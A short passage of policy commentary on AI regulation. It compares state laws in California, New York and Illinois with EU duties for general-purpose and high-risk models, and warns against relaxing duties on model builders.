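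Present rules do not match the case in which regulation backfires. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to model builders but not to specialists. In the EU, duties for general-purpose models already apply, and those for high-risk systems will follow from December 2027. The danger would arise if lawmakers relaxed the duties on model builders because they believed rules for particular uses were enough.
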